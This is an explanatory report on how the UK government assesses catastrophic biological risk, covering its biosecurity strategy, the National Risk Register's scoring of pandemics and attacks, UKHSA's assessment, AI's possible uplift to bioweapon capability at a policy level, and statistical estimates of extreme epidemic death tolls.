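# Catastrophic biological risk in UK policy, and how AI changes it

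## Biological threats and the parts of the UK state that deal with them

Biological security, or biosecurity, is the protection of people, animals, plants and the environment from harmful biological agents. These include viruses, bacteria and other organisms that cause disease, as well as toxins, which are poisons that some living things produce. Infectious agents differ from the causes of most other disasters, such as floods and explosions, because they spread. A virus copies itself in the people and animals it infects, and they carry it elsewhere, so an outbreak in one town can reach every country. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), the government's current framework, describes biological threats as self-replicating and unconfined by political or geographic boundaries.

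Suppose each infected person infects two others, and this takes a week. One case then leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth week and about a million in the twentieth. The reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above one and dies out when it is below one. Vaccines, isolation and changes in behaviour all lower it, and in this example each week of delay in introducing them doubles the number of new cases per week.

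By June 2023, according to UK government figures, COVID-19 had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK and close to seven million worldwide, and its estimated lifetime cost to the UK's public finances was £376 billion. Most outbreaks do far less harm. The UK government's 2026 progress report on its *UK Biological Security Strategy* covers a year that included outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease (a form of Ebola) in central and east Africa, hantavirus aboard a cruise ship in the South Atlantic, and meningitis B in Canterbury. The first two drew an international response, but none of the three overwhelmed the world's capacity to cope. "Catastrophic biological risk" means the chance of an event that would overwhelm that capacity.

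### Natural, accidental and deliberate threats

British policy sorts biological threats by how they begin. The first national strategy, the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018), covered risks that arise naturally, "or through the less likely event" of an accidental release from a laboratory or a deliberate attack. In 2023 ministers used almost the same definition, but dropped "less likely" and added the wider environment to the list of things that might be harmed.

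A natural threat arises without a laboratory or an attacker. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, for example, began in Guinea, spread through Liberia and Sierra Leone, and killed about 11,300 people. Roughly 60 per cent of human infectious diseases come from animals, and the UK government expects new ones to appear more often as people move into previously uninhabited land, trade and travel grow, and a warming climate shifts the range of disease-carrying insects. Natural threats also include slower ones such as drug-resistant infections, which kill almost 1.3 million people a year worldwide, about 7,600 of them in the UK.

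An accidental threat comes from people who handle dangerous organisms for legitimate reasons and lose control of them. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright, where a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared a site. The strain matched one that both used and that no longer circulated in animals. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates laboratory safety, concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains. Vets contained the outbreak after it had reached eight farms. Failing to contain the disease can be expensive, as in 2001, when a natural outbreak cost the public sector £3 billion and private businesses another £5 billion.

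Ministers believe that the danger of accidents is rising, because more laboratories now work with the most hazardous organisms than before COVID-19. More laboratories and staff mean more chances for a mistake, so accidents will become more likely unless safety in each laboratory improves enough to offset the growth. The government has not published an accident rate alongside ministers' claim. It discusses COVID-19 under natural outbreaks, but investigators have not settled how the virus first reached people, so the pandemic cannot count as a proven accident.

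A deliberate threat is one in which somebody means to cause harm. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. A more recent case is that of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The UK government says samples from him contained epibatidine, a toxin that occurs in nature and that chemists can also make. Neither anthrax nor a toxin passes readily from one person to another, so the harm in both cases was limited to the people exposed, whereas a contagious agent could spread from them to others.

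In 2018 ministers called a biological attack on the UK unlikely, and expected terrorists to go on using knives, vehicles, guns and home-made explosives. The government's later review of security and foreign policy judged that a terrorist group was likely to carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. Because that judgement covers all four kinds of weapon together, it is very little guide to the likelihood of a biological attack on its own, though it is sometimes quoted as contradicting the ministers' view.

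In the first days of an outbreak, doctors may not know whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate. Much of what they need is the same in each case: tests, hospital beds, protective equipment, and a vaccine as soon as possible. This is the practical reason for having one strategy that covers all three. Prevention differs for each. Farm inspections and disease surveillance abroad reduce natural risk, good drains and training reduce accidents, and treaties, policing and intelligence work are aimed at attackers. Finding out afterwards where an agent came from is a separate speciality, called attribution or microbial forensics.

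### Dual use, synthetic DNA and two kinds of AI model

Knowledge, tools and materials are dual use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Research into how a virus adapts to a new host can help vaccine designers prepare, and the same findings could interest someone who wanted to cause an epidemic. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) opens with a minister making this point about engineering biology, the design and alteration of living systems for practical purposes: it speeds up treatments for infectious disease and also creates openings for hostile states and groups. Dual use makes regulation awkward, because officials cannot simply sort research into a safe pile and a dangerous pile and ban the second. In 2018 ministers worried openly that heavy controls would stifle the industry the country would need in the next crisis.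 (The phrase has an older, narrower sense in defence and investment, where it means technology with both commercial and security uses. British documents contain both.)

Synthetic DNA is a good example of the problem. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T, so a gene can be stored as a text file. Sequencing machines turn the molecule into text, and synthesis companies make the molecule from text that a customer sends them, then post it. Laboratories order DNA and its chemical relative RNA in this way for diagnostics, medicines and vaccines. A scientist therefore does not always need a physical sample of an organism to work on it. The UK government noted in 2023 that researchers had already used sequence information to recreate an extinct animal virus. Locking up samples now gives less protection than it once did, so it is sensible to check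 who is placing each order and what the sequence is. These checks are called synthetic nucleic acid screening.

Language models and biological design tools are the two kinds of AI model most relevant here. A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a general-purpose system trained mainly on text. People can ask it in ordinary language to explain a paper, write a plan or advise on why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as gene sequences or protein shapes. It might predict the shape of a protein, for example, or generate a sequence for a protein that does not exist in nature. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is the best known.

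Language models and design tools raise different concerns. The main concern with language models is that a person with little training might get further than they could with textbooks and a search engine. Researchers call this gain uplift. Design tools are most useful to people who already know what to do with a protein sequence, so the concern is more about how much harm a capable person could do than about how many people could do harm. The line between the two is not firm, since a language model can run other software for its user, including design tools.

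People still have to do the laboratory work, though less of it than before. In July 2026 the UK government pointed to robotic platforms that run experiments automatically and at high speed. In its view, AI, sequencing, synthesis and automation together give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost, but it did not estimate how many more.

### Who does what in government

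The UK assigns each serious risk to a "lead government department" and has no ministry of biosecurity. Jarvis (2025), then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *Disease Control* that the lead department has to identify the risk, make sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery are in place, and pay for all this from its own budget.

A major strength of the system is that the people who would manage a disaster also manage smaller outbreaks every year, and they already know the hospitals, farms and laboratories involved. Its weak point is that a department pays for preparing for a rare catastrophe out of the same budget as its daily business, while much of the benefit would go to other departments and to the public finances as a whole. Risks that cross departmental boundaries are also hard to assign. A suspected attack with an engineered virus, for example, would involve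 health officials, the police, the armed forces and the science department at the same time. In 2018 ministers admitted that their efforts had "not always been as well co-ordinated as they could have been".

Their remedy was to put a layer of coordination on top. In 2018 that meant a board of officials answering to the Security Minister at the Home Office. Since 2023 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, has had the job. The current framework contains 15 outcomes, each with a named owner: the Cabinet Office has four, the UK Health Security Agency has three and shares another, and three departments jointly own the task of limiting the spread of infectious diseases and pests. The bodies that matter most are these:

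| Body | What it does about biological risk |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Oversees the Biological Security Strategy, keeps the government's shared picture of current threats and runs national exercises |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Leads on responsible innovation, including international norms and standards, until its abolition takes effect |
| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Prepares for, prevents and responds to threats to human health, and leads on surveillance and diagnostic tests |
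| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), with the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) | Protects animals, plants and the natural environment from disease, and leads on cleaning up contaminated places |
| Ministry of Defence, with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Defends the country against deliberate threats and leads on microbial forensics, with Dstl supplying the science |
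| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests advanced AI models and works on ways to reduce the risks from them |

Several other bodies have smaller or more specialised roles. The Department of Health and Social Care is UKHSA's parent department and runs health policy in England. The Home Office handles the border and counter-terrorism, the Foreign Office handles treaties and the international response to an outbreak, and HSE inspects laboratories. Health is largely devolved, so UKHSA's remit covers England and the health matters that remain with the UK government. Elsewhere, it works with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish agencies.

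DSIT will soon drop off the list because the government is redistributing all of its functions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July. The UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), a notice for a committee hearing on the decision, lists the recipients as the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department with science added to its title, and the culture department. AISI and AI strategy go to the Cabinet Office, so the people who test AI models will be in the same department as the people who oversee the Biological Security Strategy. The fact sheet does not specify who will take over DSIT's own biosecurity work. The business department seems the most likely, since it is taking on science and emerging technology, but this is a guess.

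### Events from 2018 to 2026

- **July 2018.** Theresa May's Conservative government published the first Biological Security Strategy, which set out in one place the work that separate departments had been doing on human, animal and plant disease.
- **11 March 2020.** The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.
- **12 June 2023.** Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the second strategy, with the aim of making the UK resilient to biological threats by 2030. In a letter to a parliamentary committee three days earlier, Dowden (2023), in *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy*, then deputy prime minister, presented it as an update of the 2018 framework in the light of COVID-19, and not a fresh start.
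- **July 2024.** Labour won the general election and Keir Starmer became prime minister. His government kept its predecessor's strategy and published progress reports on it in July 2025 and July 2026.
- **20 July 2026.** Andy Burnham, also of Labour, succeeded Starmer, who had resigned after losing the confidence of his party, as Lawless (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, reported. Starmer's ministers had published their biosecurity commitments for the coming year only six days before, and left them to Burnham's government to carry out.

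## How the National Risk Register scores biological risks

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face. Officials base it on the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that departments and local emergency planners use. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks, from plant pests to nuclear accidents. Officials score risks for likelihood and impact so that planners can compare a pandemic with a flood or a power cut.

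### From a proposed risk to a score

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department, which proposes it and makes the first assessment. The Department of Health and Social Care owns the pandemic risk. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes the steps in full, and they have changed little since.

The owner first consults experts and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. All later steps refer to this scenario, so the score for "pandemic" applies to one particular pandemic, with a stated number of people ill.

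Next, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards the period is five years, and the estimate comes from data, modelling and expert judgement. For attacks it is two years, because malicious threats can change much faster, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Analysts weigh attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They then turn this assessment into a percentage with a standard scale that UK intelligence analysts use for words such as "unlikely".

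The owner also scores impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven into one overall score. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes these thresholds:

| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
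|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Finally, specialists from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the draft, looking for missing evidence and inconsistent scoring. Officials attach a confidence rating to the result. For the 2023 register, one review group dealt specifically with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

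The register scores the likelihood of attacks over two years and of natural outbreaks over five, which makes them harder to compare directly, although the government presents the common scale as a way to do so. If the danger is constant from year to year, a 5 per cent chance over two years is about 2.5 per cent a year, and a 5 per cent chance over five years is about 1 per cent a year. An attack is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely in any given year as a natural outbreak with the same likelihood score.

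A bigger problem for catastrophic risks is that the impact scale stops too early. The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each score, from 8 to 40, 200 and 1,000, and anything above 1,000 scores 5. If the scale continued this way, COVID-19's toll of more than 200,000 would score 8, and the 840,000 deaths in the government's pandemic scenario would score 9. On the matrix planners see, a disaster that killed 1,500 people could sit in the same row as one that killed 840,000. The top row is a reasonable guide to which risks need national plans, but a poor one for deciding how much more attention one risk deserves than another.

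Scores can also change a lot when risks are reassessed. In 2025 officials had a failure of the water supply in the lowest impact band. In 2026 they moved it to the highest, after further analysis of the effects on essential services. If the new analysis is right, the old score was four bands too low. Since 2025 the government has reassessed risks on a rolling basis, which should at least shorten the time it takes to correct a bad score.

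### The biological entries in 2026

The UK government's guide shows the 2026 scores in a matrix that identifies each risk by number. The biological entries are below, with names assigned by matching those numbers to the order of the 2025 list.

| Entry | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Catastrophic (5) | 5–25% in five years |
| Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | Significant (4) | 5–25% in five years |
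| Larger-scale CBRN attacks | Catastrophic (5) | Below 5% in two years |
| Medium-scale CBRN attacks | Significant (4) | 1–5% in two years |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks | Limited (2) | 5–25% in two years |
| Accidental release from a laboratory | Limited (2) | Under 0.2% in five years |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | Significant (4) | 0.2–1% in five years |
| Highly pathogenic bird flu in animals | Moderate (3) | 1–5% in five years |
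| African swine fever | Moderate (3) | 1–5% in five years |
| African horse sickness | Moderate (3) | Under 0.2% in five years |
| Plant pest: *Agrilus planipennis*, a beetle that kills ash trees | Moderate (3) | 5–25% in five years |
| Plant pest: *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium | Limited (2) | Over 25% in five years |

The pandemic and the newly upgraded failure of the water supply are the only entries that combine catastrophic impact with a likelihood above 5 per cent. An emerging infectious disease is one that is new to the country or to people, and the government gives this year's Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks as examples. It is in the same likelihood band as a pandemic but one impact band lower, because the scenario is an outbreak that doctors contain.

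None of the CBRN rows gives the likelihood of a biological attack. Officials group several attack scenarios and plot their average scores to protect sensitive information, and a group can include both chemical and biological attacks. Averaging also tends to hide the worst scenario in a group, because each step up the scale multiplies the underlying figure. Suppose one scenario would kill five people, which scores 1 for deaths, and another would kill 2,000, which scores 5. Their average score is 3, which represents 41 to 200 deaths, although the average number of deaths is about 1,000.

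One reason for secrecy is that an attacker might learn from a precise public score which methods worry the government most. But local planners have published more than the national register does. The London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) lists a biological attack in an open urban area separately from chemical and nuclear attacks, and rates it "very high". A similar national entry would let outsiders see whether officials thought the biological threat was growing.

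The register puts the chance of an accidental laboratory release at less than one in 500 over five years and rates the harm as limited. The Cabinet Office's *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen* emphasises the containment rules that laboratories must follow. An accident that started a pandemic would do far more than limited harm, so this entry must describe a release that stays small. The pandemic entry would cover the consequences of a larger one, but its background text is about pathogens that emerge and does not address how likely a laboratory is to be the source. The register therefore gives no separate figure for the chance of an accidental or deliberate pandemic, and researchers outside government have tried to estimate it by other means.

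### The arithmetic behind the pandemic entry

The pandemic scenario rests on three rates. In the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, a web page of the register that dates from before the 2026 edition, half the population falls ill, 2.5 per cent of those people die and 4 per cent need hospital care. The same two percentages for death and hospital care appear in an internal assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence. With a population of about 67 million, the calculation is:

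- People ill: 67 million × 0.5 = 33.5 million
- Deaths: 33.5 million × 0.025 = 837,500, or about 840,000
- Hospital patients: 33.5 million × 0.04 = 1.34 million

Because the model only multiplies, an error in any rate changes the result by the same proportion. With everything else the same, a fatality rate of 1 per cent gives 335,000 deaths, and a rate of 5 per cent gives 1.675 million. The model is crude in that the hospital figure stays at 1.34 million in both cases, though a disease that killed five times as many patients would presumably also put more of them in hospital. Nobody can know the fatality rate of a new pathogen in advance, so the figure of 840,000 deaths is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

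Half the population could fall ill from a disease that is not unusually contagious. In the simplest mathematical model of an epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the reproduction number at the start. If *R* is 2 and nobody acts to slow the spread, about 80 per cent of people catch the disease, so half the population would fall ill if roughly five in eight infected people had symptoms. If everyone infected had symptoms, an *R* of about 1.4 would be enough.

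The government's scenario is "unmitigated", meaning it assumes that neither changes in behaviour nor government action reduces transmission. The total is therefore a poor comparison with COVID-19, when lockdowns and vaccines prevented many deaths. It is more useful for showing what a response has to prevent.

The likelihood is harder to make sense of. The official range of 5 to 25 per cent is supposed to apply to a scenario with 840,000 UK deaths, not to pandemics in general. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the past hundred years, which implies about an 18 per cent chance of at least one in any five-year period. That is within the official range, but none of the four killed anywhere near 840,000 people in the UK. A pandemic that severe should be rarer, and one in which every countermeasure failed should be rarer still. The Cabinet Office does not explain on its page how it derived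 the range. A figure near 5 per cent could be defensible for a pathogen capable of such harm, but a figure near 25 per cent looks more like the chance of any pandemic.

The UK government's guide to the 2026 register keeps the catastrophic score, the 5–25 per cent range and the assumption that 50 per cent of people fall ill, though it adds that the true share could be higher or lower. It does not repeat the fatality rate or the hospital rate. In June 2026, a month before the new edition, UKHSA was still using the 4 per cent hospital rate in a scenario it had adapted from the 2025 register.

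### UKHSA's separate assessment

UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), published on 11 June, is the agency's first attempt to compare health threats. It covers 22 risks, including influenza, measles, Ebola, drug-resistant gonorrhoea and extreme heat. Its method is much the same as the register's, with a reasonable worst-case scenario, a five-year period and two scores out of five. UKHSA concluded that an influenza pandemic and a new coronavirus pandemic are the greatest risks to the country's health security.

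The influenza scenario UKHSA describes is more detailed than the register's. Several waves over two years make 33.5 million people ill. Of these, 4 per cent go to hospital, and a quarter of those patients, about 335,000 people, need the highest level of critical care. The economic cost is £1.9 trillion, and children lose 270 million school days. UKHSA's description does not give a number of deaths.

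The coronavirus scenario is much milder, with ten million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. It assumes that an effective vaccine takes only about three months to develop and begin to roll out. In 2020 the UK's first vaccination outside a trial came about eleven months after scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus. Three months is an ambition for the next pandemic, which makes it an odd assumption for a worst case. The difference in deaths or cases between the two scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how the two families of virus compare, because countermeasures work fairly quickly in the coronavirus scenario and largely do not in the other.

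UKHSA sets higher thresholds for deaths than the register does. Its top band starts above 5,000 deaths, compared with 1,000 in the register. One of its scenarios is a bird flu outbreak that infects 2,000 people and kills 500 before health officials bring it under control. For deaths alone, that outbreak would score 3 with UKHSA and 4 in the register. UKHSA acknowledges that such differences cause small discrepancies in overall impact even when both documents use the same scenario.

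The likelihood of a pandemic has already caused some confusion. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reported for GB News that UKHSA put the chance of an influenza or new coronavirus pandemic above 25 per cent. UKHSA's written findings give one range, from 1–5 per cent up to more than 25 per cent, for all its respiratory risks, which include measles and tuberculosis. A figure above 25 per cent would also be hard to reconcile with the register, which gives 5–25 per cent for the scenario that UKHSA borrowed.

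UKHSA's list contains no laboratory accident and no deliberate attack. It also leaves out "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international outbreak, because UKHSA did not think its method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. The agency expects a real Disease X to resemble one of its existing scenarios. The Cabinet Office's 2026 guide, by contrast, uses Disease X as the heading for the whole pandemic risk. UKHSA's approach produces better evidence, since analysts can check a scenario for Ebola or influenza against past outbreaks, but it limits the list to threats that have already been seen. The agency also admits that modelling pandemics only for respiratory diseases may have skewed its results towards them.

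### Why antimicrobial resistance and AI have no score

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous problems that wear down the economy, security or people's way of life over years. Officials dropped chronic risks from the National Security Risk Assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers them separately, with 26 risks under seven themes.

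Antimicrobial resistance shows why officials separated chronic risks from acute ones. The register rates how likely a scenario is to happen at least once in five years. Drug-resistant infections already kill thousands of people in the UK every year, so their likelihood would be 100 per cent, which wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. A chronic risk can still be severe, and these deaths would reach the top of the register's fatality scale every year. Classifying the problem as chronic means it is handled through long-term policy, such as reducing the use of antibiotics, rather than emergency planning.

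Biosecurity is the largest of the seven themes, with six entries: antimicrobial resistance, animal disease, foodborne disease, plant pests, the expansion of engineering biology, and the collection and use of biological data. AI comes under the technology and cybersecurity theme. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. That was accurate, but it meant that the reference would not lead to a scenario or to a likelihood or impact score.

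There is a good argument for this treatment of biological risk, because AI would make some other event more likely or more severe rather than cause disease directly. In principle, analysts can include AI when they assess an attacker's capability, and the 2026 guide requires risk owners to provide evidence at each update of how chronic risks such as AI interact with acute ones. However, the guide's worked example of AI is about cyber attacks, and the published CBRN scores are averages of several kinds of attack. If officials decided that AI had doubled the chance of a biological attack, the public register might not change, because even before averaging, likelihoods of 2 per cent and 4 per cent are both in band 3.

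The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has said that AI is "supercharging" risks including the development of biological weapons, according to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026). There is no public official estimate of how large this effect is.

### Criticism of the method and the government's changes

Before 2023, the pandemic entry was for influenza. An older internal assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released is titled "Pandemic Influenza". Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap a lot with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily by the respiratory route. Other new infections had a separate entry, whose scenario in the 2017 register involved several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Planners therefore had one scenario for a very large influenza pandemic and another for a small outbreak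 of a different disease, but neither described a very large non-influenza pandemic like COVID-19.

Heather Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concluded in her July 2024 report on its first module that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She criticised the reliance on a single scenario and recommended that governments assess a wider range. She also found that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and had thought too little about stopping its spread. An unmitigated scenario is a sensible way to measure what is at stake, but it encourages this habit, because a planner who starts from 840,000 deaths can easily move on to planning mortuary space without asking how many of those deaths the country could avoid.

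By the time she reported, the government's *National Risk Register* (2023) had already replaced the influenza scenario with what the Cabinet Office called "a more generic pandemic scenario". Officials also added variations for planners to consider: a new coronavirus, a new sexually transmitted infection and a new enterovirus. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but occasionally attack the nervous system.

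The numbers hardly changed, though. The government's 2011 influenza strategy already planned for half the population falling ill, with up to 2.5 per cent of them dying and up to 4 per cent needing hospital care. The wording is also still unsettled. The Cabinet Office's page describes the scenario as a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", which is close to a contradiction, and later calls it an influenza-like illness. Officials defend the respiratory focus by arguing that, judging by pandemics since 1900, respiratory pathogens are the most likely cause of the next one. That is a good reason to plan for such a disease first, but it does not explain why the only published death toll still comes from influenza planning, when the government could have published estimates for the variations too.

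Two earlier reviews examined the method as a whole. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee argued that the government was too secretive about risk and gave too little attention to unlikely events with very large impacts. It called for a new office for preparedness under a government chief risk officer. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the classified assessment at the Cabinet Office's request, urged officials to use several scenarios for a risk and to examine how one failure leads to others.

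The government has made the most progress on openness and outside challenge. It now describes its approach to the register as "transparent by default", and in 2025 Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, wrote that outside experts had come in to challenge the classified assessments. It has done less on organisation than the Lords wanted. In November 2026, five years after the first committee reported, the National Resilience Committee was still asking for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and for a chief resilience officer (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026).

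Progress has been slowest on emergencies that happen together. Jarvis (2026, *National Security*) told Parliament in March that officials "are encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update, which is weaker than the requirement to provide evidence about chronic risks. UKHSA assesses each of its risks in isolation, except for one winter scenario that combines influenza, norovirus and other seasonal illnesses. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee judged that most resilience plans are out of date because they deal with one crisis at a time.

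The supply of medicines is one example of what this can miss. The committee found that the UK imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics from China, and that the UK's last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. Bacterial infections often follow viral ones, so a respiratory pandemic that also interrupted those imports would kill people whom doctors could otherwise have saved, but the official calculation would still use a fatality rate of 2.5 per cent.

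## Estimating risks worse than the official scenarios

Officials leave highly unlikely extremes out of a reasonable worst-case scenario, so the register doesn't show how likely a pandemic several times deadlier than the official one might be. Researchers outside government have tried to estimate this from past death tolls, surveys of experts and step-by-step models of an attack. For the very worst events, their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

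### What counts as a global catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017), Schoch-Spana, Cicero, Adalja and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University proposed a definition that later researchers have often used. A global catastrophic biological risk is an event in which a biological agent could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The agent may have emerged naturally, escaped from a laboratory or been released by an attacker. Unchecked, the event would cause great loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies or global security.

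COVID-19 is a borderline case. It caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to World Health Organization figures in *For the Good of the Globe*, and governments did not stop it from spreading worldwide. But several countries kept infections low for a year or more, vaccines arrived within a year, and states kept functioning. The influenza pandemic of 1918 is a stronger case, since doctors had no vaccine against it and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed. But it is hard to show that it did sustained damage to governments or global security, partly because the First World War was damaging both at the same time.

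The definition sets no minimum death toll, and it covers events that *could* get out of control, including ones that a good response stops. Almost any new, fast-spreading pathogen might qualify at first. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, commented in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017) that people may well fail to recognise the scale of an event that goes on to kill 100 million.

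Other researchers use a higher threshold. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) loosely defines a global catastrophe as 100 million deaths, which excludes COVID-19 and, on most estimates, the 1918 pandemic. But the world had fewer than two billion people in 1918. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) calculates that the 1918 pandemic killed 5.7 people per thousand each year, compared with 0.33 for COVID-19. Three years at the 1918 rate would kill about 140 million people today. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) counts as catastrophic only events that could severely damage human civilisation and perhaps threaten its survival, and calls COVID-19 a "warning shot".

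### Extrapolating from past death tolls

One way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented epidemic is to fit a curve to past ones and extend it. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for almost 40 per cent of the deaths.

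Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The best-known example is a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). If α is 0.5, an epidemic ten times as large is only about three times as rare. If α is below 1, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of the observed data never settles, because sooner or later a new record event pushes it up again.

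Cirillo and Taleb adjusted their model so that no epidemic could kill more people than are alive. Their best estimate of α was about 0.6. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, the adjusted model gave an expected toll of 20.1 million, compared with a simple average of 13.9 million. They concluded that governments should plan for extremes and never base precautions on the average result of an epidemic model. Their warning about averages seems right, but α is poorly known, because the standard error they report allows values above 1, which would make the theoretical average finite.

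In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than a power law's, fits equally well. The two distributions differ most for death tolls beyond the range of the data. With Corral's fitted values, about 4 per cent of epidemics on this list would kill more than 100 million people under the power law, and about 1.6 per cent under the log-normal. For a toll above one billion, the figures are 1.7 per cent and 0.25 per cent, a sevenfold difference.

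Corral also pointed out large gaps in the historical record. The list has about one epidemic every two years since 2000, but only one between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. Medieval Europe and Asia surely had more than one. If historians recorded the largest epidemics and missed the small ones, the list overstates the share of epidemics that were large.

Marani and colleagues used a fuller record, of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, and allowed the rate at which epidemics begin to change over time. They stopped in 1945 because modern vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics. They also found a heavy tail. But in March 2023 the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected estimates are much less alarming:

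| Event | Average gap, as first published | Average gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| As intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| As intense as COVID-19 might have been without countermeasures | 209 years | 523 years |
| As intense as the 1918 pandemic | 400 years | 879 years |

Marani and colleagues originally put the chance of the middle event in a 100-year lifetime at 38 per cent. The corrected figure is 17 per cent, but 38 per cent still appears in the summary box of the corrected paper.

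These estimates offer a rough check on the register. The official pandemic scenario has 12.5 deaths per thousand people. Spread over two years, the length of UKHSA's influenza scenario, this is about six per thousand a year, close to the 1918 rate. An average gap of 879 years means a chance of about 0.6 per cent in any five years, whereas the official range starts at 5 per cent. Even if new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible in the coming decades, the chance would be only about 1.7 per cent. The comparison is inexact because a country can fare worse than the world average, but it adds to the suspicion that the official range describes the chance of any pandemic rather than one with 840,000 UK deaths.

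The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) describe another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 as "a certainty". That is reasonable over several centuries, but the corrected estimate for the next five years is about 4 per cent.

Extrapolation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. *Global health 2050* instead favours simulating tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics, using data on how diseases jump to people and spread. Simulations can in principle allow for air travel and modern medicine, but modellers still have to assume how often the worst pathogens appear.

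### How a rare event can dominate expected deaths

Expected deaths are the number an event would kill multiplied by its chance of happening. Suppose there are five kinds of event, each 100 times as deadly as the one before and ten times as rare:

| Deaths per event | One event every | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 years | 1,000 |
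| 10 million | 1,000 years | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 years | 100,000 |

The last row contributes 90 per cent of the total. But a typical century would include only the first three kinds of event, so its average would be about 1,100 deaths a year, 1 per cent of the true figure.

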